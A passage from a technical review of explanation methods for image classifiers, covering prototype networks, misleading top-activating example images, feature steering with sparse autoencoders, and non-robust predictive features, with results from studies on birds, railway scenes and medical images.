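| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 1.7 | 8.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, repaired | 0.1 | 9.0 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
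| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 8.4 | 30.0 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 27.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 1.7 | 20.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

ProtoPNet's scores depended most on pixels outside the box, and the repair almost removed that dependence without lowering accuracy. The repair helped ProtoPool much less, perhaps because ProtoPool already uses a different similarity function. TesNet got its best results from covering random rectangles alone, which adds almost no training time, whereas the second run through the network makes training about 40 percent longer.

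These figures come from changes chosen to lower the score as much as possible, so they show how much the surroundings can affect a score, not how much they usually do. A fall of 24 percent doesn't mean that 24 percent of an ordinary score comes from outside the box. The test still gives a fair reason not to treat the box as a complete explanation, because the viewer can't tell when the surroundings matter.

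### Do people see the same likeness?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering two kinds of heat map and the prototype-based classifiers ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. In the prototype studies, participants rated how similar the patches in each matched pair looked, without seeing the classifier's scores.

For ProtoTree, there was almost no correlation between people's ratings and the scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations between rankings were −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies. A negative correlation here indicates agreement with the classifier, but neither result was statistically significant. The reported p-values correspond to only about ten data points each, too few to rule out moderate agreement.

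The ProtoTree result may also look worse than it is. *This looks like what?*, a survey of prototype networks by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), reproduces one of the study's examples, in which the scores range only from 0.960 to 0.993. If most of the rated pairs had scores that close together, the correlation would have been low even if people broadly agreed with the classifier. But some of the pairs in that example look quite different to a person despite their very high scores.

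Participants also used the prototypes to classify new photographs. A full ProtoTree can require up to ten decisions in a row, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants made only the last two. For each, they judged whether a stored patch was present in the photograph, and their two answers led to one of four species. They reached the right species 33.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. If the two judgments were independent and equally hard, participants got each one right about 58 percent of the time. They correctly answered 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple practice tree, so their difficulty was probably with the patches rather than the tree.

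Participants saw ProtoPNet's explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was correct. When the classifier's label was right, they chose correctly 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for people who saw Grad-CAM heat maps. This is surprising because prototypes are supposed to add information about what to look for, though the two groups also saw different classifiers and displays. In a separate task, people accepted 53.6 percent of ProtoPNet's wrong labels as correct.

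*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of these studies because people differ greatly when they rate something as vague as similarity on a fine scale, and because hiding the scores kept participants from following the classifier's actual reasoning. The second criticism applies to the task of choosing among four species, where the scores might have helped. But showing the scores while asking whether two patches look alike would make little sense, because people could copy the answer.

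### Alike in what respect?

The first criticism is about more than questionnaire design, because two patches can be alike in one respect and different in another. A robin's breast and a brick may have the same color but not the same shape or texture. If participants are asked how similar the two are, without being told in what respect, each has to choose what to compare. Mann notes that an example has to make clear in what respect the things it stands for are alike.

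The respect in which people compare images also depends on what else they are looking at. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, studied how people compared images when another image served as context. In one case the images were a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. The cart can be grouped with the dog because both images show animals, or with the canoe because both show vehicles. With a deer as context, people picked the canoe as the odd one out, while a model that ignored the context picked the dog.

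Context can change which picture is the odd one out. Suppose each picture has one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle", so that the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (1, 1). The dog and the canoe tie because each has a squared distance of 1 from the cart. If the deer makes the animal difference count four times as much, the canoe's squared distance rises to 4 while the dog's stays at 1, so the canoe becomes the odd one out. Born and colleagues built a model that learns such weights from the context image. It predicted people's choices up to 15 percent more accurately than a version without context.

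ProtoPNet gives every number in its vectors the same weight in every comparison, whatever the viewer has in mind. Its distance between two vectors is also the same in both directions, whereas the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people often judge one thing to be more like a second than the second is like the first. No single distance can reproduce everything people mean by "looks like", so it is unreasonable to demand that the classifier's similarity scores always match the viewer's judgments. It would be enough for the display to show which aspect of similarity matters for a particular match.

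### Finding out what a match depends on

Changing a single property of the image and scoring the match again can show whether the match depends on that property. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents such a method for ProtoPNet's prototypes. Suppose a robin's breast matches a stored patch with a score of 6. If turning the breast gray lowers the score to 1, but changing its outline lowers it only to 5.8, the match depends mainly on color. The viewer then knows to count a reddish breast of any shape as a match. Elhadri and colleagues favor this approach over asking a language model to describe the patch, because the description may be unrelated to how the classifier made the match.

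A low score for the edited photograph could have more than one cause. Besides changing the color, turning a robin's breast gray can weaken its contrast with the wing, and a gray-breasted robin may be unlike anything in the training photographs. The result might also differ for another robin, so it would be safer to repeat the edit on several photographs before giving viewers a rule.

Other researchers have tried to build clearer matches into the classifier. The survey by Elhadri and colleagues covers 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and describes several such attempts:

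- ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype, so that the viewer can look for what they share.
- PIP-Net trains its prototypes to match the same kind of part consistently, uses fewer of them, and can decline to give a label when nothing matches.
- LucidPPN separates color from shape and texture, so the viewer can tell how much color contributes.
- ProtoViT breaks prototypes into smaller pieces and drops those that don't matter.
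- ProtoPFaith replaces the enlarged grid with a calculation of how much each pixel contributed to the match, which addresses the misplaced box.

With ProtoConcepts and PIP-Net, the viewer still has to work out how the patches are alike. Purity, a common measure for PIP-Net, is the share of a prototype's patches that overlap the same labeled part of the object. A prototype whose patches all overlap a bird's breast has perfect purity, but a viewer still doesn't know whether a gray breast would match. LucidPPN shows whether color matters, but doesn't distinguish shape from texture.

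It is hard to say how much better the newer models are. A survey by Elhadri and colleagues found no agreed way to evaluate the models' explanations and few tests with experts on real tasks. Training the same model again can produce different prototypes, so what a person learns about one version may not apply to the next. Prototype networks also remain less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, and the survey concludes that they have not become a competitive alternative to explaining an ordinary classifier after training.

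A clear match can also reveal a fault in the classifier. When researchers trained PIP-Net to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, one of its prototypes for "benign" showed a colored patch that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A doctor can recognize such a patch in a new photograph without training, and so predict that the classifier may classify a malignant lesion as benign if it has a colored patch beside it.

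## Example images that give a wrong idea of a feature

The colored patch beside the benign skin lesions was easy to recognize because the prototype showed little else. Top-activating images usually show whole scenes, and nine scenes can have a lot in common besides the feature, so a viewer may find a rule that fits all nine but fails on most other images.

### A robin detector that is usually wrong

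In a hypothetical case, a researcher runs 50,000 photographs through a classifier and looks at the nine that activate one feature most strongly. All nine show robins, so she calls the feature a robin detector. But the feature is active on 500 of the photographs, and only 150 of those, or 30 percent, show robins.

She may have gone wrong because she looked only at the highest activations. The feature might respond to any patch of reddish orange, most strongly to a robin's breast and less strongly to rusty gates and brick walls. Or the unit might be polysemantic, responding most strongly to robins and less strongly to the fronts of cars. Either way, robins activate the feature, but her description is too narrow.

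If the robins are incidental and the feature responds to birch bark, as in the earlier example, she would be wrong about the nine pictures too. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, mention that it can be similarly hard to tell whether a unit responds to airplanes in general or only to airplanes in the sky.

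Looking at weaker activations would reveal the mistake in all these cases, because the other 350 pictures contain no robins. This check would not help if every birch in the dataset had a robin in it.

The 30 percent is the feature's precision as a robin detector, the share of active images that show a robin. Its recall is the share of robin images that activate it. If the dataset contains 200 robin images, the recall is 150 ÷ 200, or 75 percent. Someone who uses the name to predict which photographs activate the feature will be right about three quarters of the robin images but will miss 350 of the 500 images that activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) swaps the two terms because it treats the description as a prediction of the activation.

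Overall accuracy would hide the problem. Someone who used the name "robin detector" to predict when the feature is active would be right for 49,600 of the 50,000 photographs, or 99.2 percent, because most of them neither show a robin nor activate the feature. A better measure is the number of photographs that do both divided by the number that do at least one, which is 150 ÷ 550, or 27 percent.

A description can also be too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets and a collection of images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits every image that activates the unit, but it also fits the bear, monkey and flamingo, which don't. "Dog" is too narrow because it leaves out the cat, which does activate the unit. On the overlap measure, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

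A common way to check a description of a feature is to show people the top-activating images and ask whether the description fits. This check cannot detect a description that is too broad. For example, "robin", "bird" and "animal" would all get a perfect score on the researcher's nine pictures.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by taking correct descriptions, either removing half of a concept's labels at random or adding about as many wrong labels as there were right ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures reliably detected both changes. Correlation was one of them, but only when calculated over a normal range of images. When half of the images came from the top 0.2 percent of activations, it detected the added labels for only about 60 percent of units, down from almost all. Chiaburu and colleagues' automated score also uses half strongly activating and half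 random images, so it may rate broad descriptions too highly.

### Below the highest activations

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested whether ResNet-50 mostly ignores weak activations. They set each unit to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the classifier's accuracy and error score on 50,000 images. They then calculated how much of each unit's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

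The top 15 images accounted for 0.26 percent of the effect on average, and the top 100 for 1.5 percent. The top tenth of all images accounted for only 31 percent. The top 15 are therefore too few to represent what the unit does, though it is reasonable to look at them first because each matters more than eight times as much as an average image.

Images that activate a unit weakly can also show a different subject from those that activate it most strongly. One unit in a late layer responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs. A viewer who saw only the top images would have no reason to expect the unit to respond to dogs.

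Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts. To test a description, they had a model estimate how likely each concept was to appear in each of 10,000 new images, used these estimates to predict the unit's activations, and compared the predictions with the real activations. For ResNet-50, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.19 for three older methods that focus on high activations, and 0.38 for the best version of the new method. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in activations. Replacing a unit's real activations with those predicted from the new descriptions caused only about 7 percent less disruption than replacing them with a constant average.

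La Rosa and colleagues instead divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for the combination of up to three labeled concepts that best matched each range. They then inspected 128 units by hand and found unrelated concepts in about 85 percent of them, compared with 31 percent in an earlier study that looked only at the highest activations. One unit, for example, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths. Other units stayed on one subject but became more specific, such as one that responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments are subjective, and some increase was likely because a unit now had to be consistent across all five ranges to avoid being counted.

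Some weak activations are meaningless, however. In the lowest range, 93 percent of units got vague descriptions such as "black or blue or gray", which the method also produced for untrained networks. In the top three ranges, at most 1 percent of units did. So the precision of a description depends on how strong an activation has to be to count. If most of the 350 pictures without robins barely activated the feature, the 30 percent precision would understate how well "robin detector" describes it.

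### When viewers don't mind a repeated background

Sometimes the example images contain a clue that something is wrong, such as the same background in every picture, but the viewer has to notice it and see it as a fault. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether viewers do this, using a simulated classifier that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger.

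The 59 participants first watched a video about this kind of explanation. Using the example of recognizing a dog, it warned them that example images can be too similar, which leaves doubt about whether the classifier will recognize other images. In each of 128 trials, participants saw a photograph and the decision "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether the decision was correct. They then saw five more photographs that supposedly activated the classifier in a similar way, and rated how well the classifier had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

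Müller and Klausing varied four properties of these photographs: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing, and the background. Each property matched the original photograph either in all five examples or in only two or three. The first three properties were relevant to danger, but the background was not, because all the photographs came from the same railway testing facility and the scenes differed only superficially.

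A property that stays the same suggests that the classifier uses it, and one that varies suggests that it doesn't. Participants should therefore have given higher ratings when the relevant properties stayed the same and the background varied.

| Property | Rating when same | Rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
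| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

People clearly favored consistency in the relevant properties, most of all in distance. The difference for the background was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but it was in the wrong direction, towards consistent backgrounds. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so any average preference for varied backgrounds must have been tiny.

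The average was near zero mainly because the background made little difference to most participants' ratings, not because strong preferences cancelled out. For 40 of the 59 participants, the background changed the average rating by less than five points. Another 14 preferred the same background, and 5 preferred variety.

When the distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. But a varying distance with a constant background suggests that the classifier has learned to recognize a place instead of a dangerous situation, which is a serious fault. When all three relevant properties stayed the same, the background made no difference to the ratings.

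Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have replaced the hard question of what the classifier had learned with the easier question of whether the pictures showed the things that matter for danger. They may have ignored the background because it doesn't matter for danger. Or they may have wanted at least something to match.

People in the study rated how well the classifier had done its job, rather than saying what it relied on or whether it would work elsewhere, so the study does not show that they failed to notice the repeated background. Asking them to predict the classifier's decision for the same person in a new place would be more informative. In the husky experiment by Colin, Fel and colleagues, where people had to predict labels and could compare two classes, heat maps did help them learn that the background mattered.

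The participants were also not railway experts, and they saw still photographs instead of moving scenes. But real example images may be harder to judge, because they might all come from the countryside or all show sunny weather without any scene appearing twice. Someone looking for features that will fail in a new setting should probably ask whether each property the images share would still be present there, even if it seems too unimportant to mention.

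### Cues that nobody has pointed out

A general warning about similarity may be too vague to help. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared people who knew about possible misleading cues with people who did not.

The researchers created faulty classifiers by adding a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding this cue to images of other classes changed their predicted label to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time. For a sound classifier, this had to happen less than 10 percent of the time.

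In the experiment with people, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a label depends on a user-supplied concept. A comparison group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

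| Explanation | Sound, not told of cues | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the faulty classifier, and only when they knew about the cues. The other explanations had some use, since people who saw them rated the faulty classifier 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and seeing influential training images lowered people's ratings of the sound classifier just as much.

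TCAV can detect the tag only if someone thinks to test for it. Heat maps don't require this, but in separate measurements they often highlighted the tag even when the classifier did not rely on it. When the image contained no tag, the heat maps gave little sign that the classifier was faulty. Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect with either method, even when the researchers knew to look for them.

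*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation. But even if explanations of faulty and sound classifiers differ measurably, a person still has to notice the difference and know what it means.

### Changing the feature instead of only watching it

If two properties always occur together, no selection of existing images can show which one activates the feature. Researchers can instead change the feature's activation inside the network and observe the effects.

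Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, did this with systems that connect an image network to a language model. They gave the image network a blank white picture and added a feature's direction to the activations at every position in one layer:

a′ = a + αd

Here a is the original list of activations, d is the feature's direction (found with an SAE), and α sets the strength of the change. They then asked the language model what the picture showed. The picture was blank, so no bird or background could skew the answer.

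For one feature, the top-activating images led the language model to describe a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. With the blank picture, it described a dense tangle of thin branches with small dark berries. This case is much like the invented robin in the birch.

Overall, however, the blank picture worked less well than example images. The researchers had an image generator draw each description and checked whether the result activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For the image network in Gemma 3, it did so 67.5 percent of the time with the blank picture and 79.1 percent with the top five images and their heat maps. Adding the feature's direction while the language model looked at the top images raised the figure to 83.8 percent.

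The combination did little to stop the language model from mistaking a background for an animal. In another system, InternVL3, the researchers examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. For 125 of them, the top images with heat maps led to a description of an animal, while the blank picture led to a description of a background. Adding the direction reduced this number only to 117. It was 19 when the top images showed only the active patches, so hiding the rest of the picture may prevent most of these mistakes. The 300 features are not typical, and the counts assume that the descriptions from the blank picture were right.

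A description in words may still be too vague to separate similar features. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore turn the changed activations back into a picture. They take a real photograph, find the patches where the feature is most active, and change the activations h of each patch to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

where z is the feature's activation in that patch and w is its direction. If γ is 1, nothing changes. If γ is 0, the feature's contribution disappears, and if γ is 3, it triples. A second network, trained to rebuild photographs from activations, then draws the result. In the invented case, if lowering the feature removed the birch bark and left the robin as it was, the researcher would know that her description was wrong.

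One real feature was active on birds with pale tails, but the images that activated it most could also suggest that it responded to a certain tail position or to birds in flight. Increasing the feature's activation turned the tail bright white, which indicated that it responded to color.

Gu and colleagues tested the method by showing a language model an explanation and two new photographs that were similar overall, and asking which activated the feature more. They used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and image network. With DINOv3 on one set of bird photographs, the language model chose correctly 66.3 percent of the time when the explanation had only top-activating images, 73.0 percent when it also had low-activation images, and 74.8 percent when it had altered images as well. The altered images helped in seven of eight combinations, though usually by less than two percentage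 points. Most of the improvement came from the low-activation images, which are much easier to produce. Because a language model made all the choices, it is still unclear how much the altered images would help people.

### What an intervention can get wrong

Another network generates the altered picture and may add changes of its own. For example, if white tails mostly appear on flying birds in its training images, it might also make the bird look more as if it were flying. Gu and colleagues checked whether the feature responded to the altered picture in the intended direction. It did so only 64.4 percent of the time for features of single patches, and 87.0 percent of the time for features that summarize the whole image, for which they changed many related patch features together. It would be sensible to show viewers only the pictures that pass this check.

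What activates a feature often matches what the feature does once it is active, but the two can differ. Both interventions use the direction from the SAE's decoder, so they show the effect of adding the feature. To recognize the feature in a new photograph, however, a person needs to know what the encoder responds to.

Descriptions made by adding a feature to a blank picture also depend on the language model. Ferrando and colleagues found that larger language models gave better descriptions of the same features, so a poor description does not necessarily mean the feature is hard to describe. Random directions produced much worse results than real features, which shows that the descriptions contain information about the feature. But a blank picture with one feature added is unlike the network's usual inputs, so the network's response may not be typical.

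Switching a feature off can also be misleading. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) selected eight features that seemed easy to interpret, such as cabin windows and landing gear, from an aircraft classifier. Blurring the area around a feature's most active spot changed the label in 22 percent of images, compared with 4.5 percent for a random area of the same size. Switching the feature off everywhere in the image never changed the label.

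The classifier may still use landing gear, because several features may carry the same evidence, as Sharma suggests and as with the many units matched to "airplane". The blurring does not settle whether it does either, because it covered up to nine of the 49 positions in the image and removed everything there. For one feature, all 50 of the strongest examples came from Boeing 737s, and most showed the rear landing gear but some showed the engine. Blurring that area shows that something in it matters to the classifier, but not whether it is the wheels, the engine or the shape of the fuselage between them.

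## Predictive features that people cannot see

People can see the wheels, engines and fuselage of a Boeing 737, so a person who knew which of them mattered to the aircraft classifier could look for it in the next photograph. But people may be unable to see other features that a classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues found that a classifier can label ordinary photographs fairly well from patterns so faint that people don't notice when someone replaces them with other patterns. To the extent that classifiers rely on such patterns, a person could study every example image and heat map and still be unable to judge the next photograph as the classifier does.

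### Useful and robust features

A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, where y is the true label, +1 or −1. To define robustness, Ilyas and colleagues add an adversary who may make a small change δ to each picture, such as moving every pixel by up to 1.6 percent of the brightness range, and who always picks the change that hurts the feature most. With f rescaled to have a variance of 1 as well as an average of 0, f is robustly useful if

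average of [the lowest y·f(x + δ) the adversary can reach] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful feature is non-robust if the adversary can push this average below zero. On balance, the feature then points toward the wrong label.

A feature can predict almost perfectly and still be this fragile. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) borrows Tsipras and colleagues' idea that many features, each nearly useless alone, can add up to one that is useful but non-robust. The following toy case adapts that idea.

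Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels and its label shifts every pixel by 0.03, up for +1 and down for −1. Each pixel also has its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which hides the shift. A guess based on a single pixel would be right 51.2 percent of the time. Averaging all the pixels keeps the shift at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Because the shift is then three times that standard deviation, the sign of the average gives the right label for about 99.9 percent of pictures.

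If an adversary moves each pixel by 0.06 in the direction opposite to its shift of 0.03, the shift becomes −0.03, and the average gives the wrong label for about 99.9 percent of pictures. This change is only 6 percent of each pixel's usual noise. For features that are weighted sums of pixels, Goh shows that robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus the adversary's per-pixel limit ε times the feature's sensitivity. Here, robust usefulness is 0.949 − 31.6ε, which is zero at ε = 0.03 and −0.949 at ε = 0.06.

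A classifier may learn such a feature even when a visible one is available. Suppose the picture contains one large mark, whose brightness has the same noise but shifts by 1 instead of 0.03. The mark alone gives the right label 84 percent of the time, and the adversary can reduce this only to 83 percent. Training favors accuracy, so the classifier will rely mainly on the 10,000 pixels, while a person will see only the mark. A very attentive person might notice that pictures with one label are slightly brighter overall, but they could not if the label raised half of the pixels and lowered the other half in a fixed, scattered pattern, which would leave the arithmetic the same.

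Robustness is defined by how a feature responds to changes in pixels, not by whether people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Goh gives the example of a feature that combines a measure of how reddish a robin's breast is with a component that reacts strongly to tiny pixel changes but predicts nothing. This feature can count as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the color of the breast. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures but respond that their experiments rule them out.

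### Training on pictures that look mislabeled

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and trucks. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training picture, they then chose a new class, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog, found a small change that made the classifier predict that class, and stored the altered picture under the new label. A person still sees a dog, so the whole collection looks mislabeled. The researchers then trained a new classifier only on the altered pictures and tested it on normal photographs with their true labels. They repeated the experiment with a reduced version of ImageNet.

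| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Reduced ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. When the researchers chose the new class at random, ears and tails had no connection with the label, so the classifier could hardly have learned from them. (Goh found that a little visible information leaks through, but only enough for a small amount of accuracy.)

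The version with fixed classes is a harder test. If every dog carries the label "airplane", ears and tails predict the training labels perfectly. A classifier that relied on them would get almost every normal photograph wrong, yet this one got 43.7 percent right. The result also answers the point about mixtures. If the features were such mixtures, altering a picture would have flipped only the part that predicts nothing and left the reddish breast tied to the wrong label.

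The second classifier does in a sense copy the first, which learned from correct labels, but it can do so only through changes to the images that people can't see. What it learns from these changes also helps it classify unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain similar patterns.

The experiment can also be run in reverse. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) points out that someone could make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer, such as "bird" for cats, about 43.7 percent of the time by altering every training picture in ways that a person checking by eye would not notice. The training labels would all still be correct.

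### Training a classifier to ignore them

The usual way to discourage non-robust features is adversarial training. At each step, a program looks for the allowed change that most increases the classifier's error on a picture, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. In the notation of Ilyas and colleagues, where L is the error, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

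average of [the highest L(x + δ, y) over all allowed δ]

In the toy case, adversarial training with a limit of 0.06 would teach the classifier to ignore the 10,000 pixels and use the mark. Accuracy on untouched pictures would fall from 99.9 percent to 84 percent, but accuracy under attack would rise from almost zero to 83 percent.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the pictures. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until both produced nearly the same activations in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained classifier. The adjusted picture should contain the features that this classifier uses and little else that predicts the label. An ordinary classifier trained on the adjusted pictures resisted attacks to some extent, which suggested that vulnerability to them comes from the data rather than the training method.

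Later tests make that conclusion doubtful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under attack, an adversarially trained classifier was 61.6 percent accurate and an ordinary one trained on filtered pictures was 2.0 percent accurate. It also reports that the filtered pictures still contain non-robust features. The experiment with mislabeled pictures does not depend on the filtering, so it remains the better evidence that non-robust features exist.

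### The cost and benefit in medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mislabeling experiment on five collections of medical images, including CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides. The researchers changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range and chose the new labels at random. Classifiers trained on the altered images and their new labels did much better than guessing in all five collections. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.24 percent on the tissue slides of PathMNIST, compared with 11 percent for guessing, and 81.62 percent on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, compared with 50 percent.

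They then trained other classifiers adversarially, so that these would rely mostly on robust features. They compared them with ordinary classifiers on the original test images and on versions altered in ways such as noise, blur, JPEG compression and changed contrast. The table gives the accuracy in percent for the tissue slides and the OctMNIST retinal scans.

| Dataset | All features, original images | Mostly robust, original images | All features, altered images | Mostly robust, altered images |
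|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55 | 76.08 | 24.89 | 45.78 |
| OctMNIST | 82.90 | 72.60 | 27.72 | 60.90 |

Suppressing non-robust features lowered scores on the original images by 2 to 12 points, depending on the collection. On altered images, the classifiers that used all features scored 8 to 33 points lower than those with non-robust features suppressed in four of the five collections.

Which classifier is better for a hospital therefore depends on how often its images differ from the training images. For the tissue slides, the more robust classifier would do better overall if more than about 37 percent of the slides looked like the altered ones, since it would gain 20.89 points on those and lose 12.47 points on the rest. For the retinal scans, the threshold is about 24 percent. These are high shares for blurred or noisy images, but if a hospital uses a different scanner, all its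 images might differ from the training images.

The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of non-robust features. Adversarial training may also teach a classifier to tolerate noise and blur in general, and even the more robust classifier lost 30 points on the altered tissue slides. However, the classifiers trained only on non-robust features usually lost about as much as the ordinary ones, as would be expected if those features caused the losses. The exception was the chest X-rays, where the classifier trained only on non-robust features still did well on altered images and adversarial training gave no advantage. So non-robust features, which by definition fail against an adversary, don't always fail when conditions change.

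Mouton and colleagues list other limits. Their images were only 32 pixels on a side, all the classifiers had the same design, and the alterations were artificial. They say that the altered training images would look unchanged to a radiologist, but they did not test this. A specialist might see more than a layperson, though images this small contain little detail.

Robust classifiers may be easier to explain. For a CT slice showing a right kidney, an adversarially trained classifier's heat map concentrated on relevant anatomy and changed little after the image was adversarially altered, while the ordinary classifier's map looked almost like noise. A noisy map may still accurately show what a classifier uses, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations designed to look readable hide predictive features that people cannot see.

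### Errors on ordinary photographs

Non-robust features might also mislead a classifier in unaltered pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. Both were right about 33,071 and both were wrong about 9,787. Only the ordinary classifier was right about another 5,002, as expected if non-robust features usually help. But only the adversarially trained classifier was right about the remaining 2,140, or 4.3 percent of the total. The researchers call these photographs "jammed" because they think non-robust features drowned out good visible evidence.

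They then filtered fine detail out of the photographs. A moderate filter raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the jammed photographs from 0 to 31.8 percent and lowered its accuracy on the photographs that both classifiers had labeled correctly from 100 to 85.1 percent. A stronger filter lowered its accuracy on the 5,002 photographs that only it had labeled correctly from 100 to 23.7 percent. These results are consistent with fine detail misleading the classifier on the jammed photographs and helping it on those that only it had labeled correctly.

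The rise from zero is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers selected the jammed photographs from those the ordinary classifier got wrong, so any change to its answers could raise its score but not lower it. The classifier may have been close to the right answer on many of them. Its average confidence was 52 percent on these photographs, compared with 66 percent on the photographs that only it got right. Two ordinary classifiers trained separately would also disagree about some photographs, and the 2,140 would be easier to interpret if compared with the number of those disagreements.

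Zhang and colleagues also combined the fine detail of a jammed photograph with the coarse structure of one that both classifiers had labeled correctly. The combined image received the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17 percent of cases. When they took a jammed photograph apart and put its own pieces back together, the wrong label returned 99.9 percent of the time, so the procedure itself did not remove the effect. The fine detail misled the classifier almost only when it was paired with its original coarse structure. This makes it hard to explain with examples, because an example has to show a property that other images share, and the researchers could almost never transfer the supposed property to another image.

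The set of jammed photographs also changes with small edits and with the design of the network. Trimming 2 percent from the edges of the photographs and enlarging them back to their original size removed 738 from the set and added 873 others. Sets from different network designs mostly shared less than 15 percent of their combined photographs. A person who learned which photographs jam one classifier would therefore know little about which ones jam another.

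### Patterns in the data or quirks of one network

Nakkiran showed that small changes can fool a classifier without involving any useful feature. He searched for changes that made one network give a chosen wrong label while ten other networks, trained on the same task from different random starts, kept giving the right one. The search minimized

L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, right label)

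where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. These changes fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time. Changes made in the usual way fooled a new network 52.1 percent of the time.

He then repeated the experiment but gave every picture the label of the next class. A classifier trained on pictures with the usual changes correctly labeled 23.7 percent of normal CIFAR-10 photographs. One trained on pictures with his changes correctly labeled only 2.5 percent, well below chance. It gave the next class's label 75.9 percent of the time, because it had learned from visible features such as ears and tails, as a person would have.

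Even with the usual changes, the classifier in this experiment gave the next class's label 40.4 percent of the time, more often than it gave the true label. It had learned from both visible and invisible patterns. With a different limit on the changes, it followed the invisible patterns slightly more often than the visible ones, 33.2 percent of the time compared with 27.3 percent. How much a classifier relies on invisible patterns when visible ones contradict them evidently depends on how the experimenter makes the invisible patterns.

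Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern. Each picture is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10 percent of the training labels are wrong. A simple classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the training pictures.

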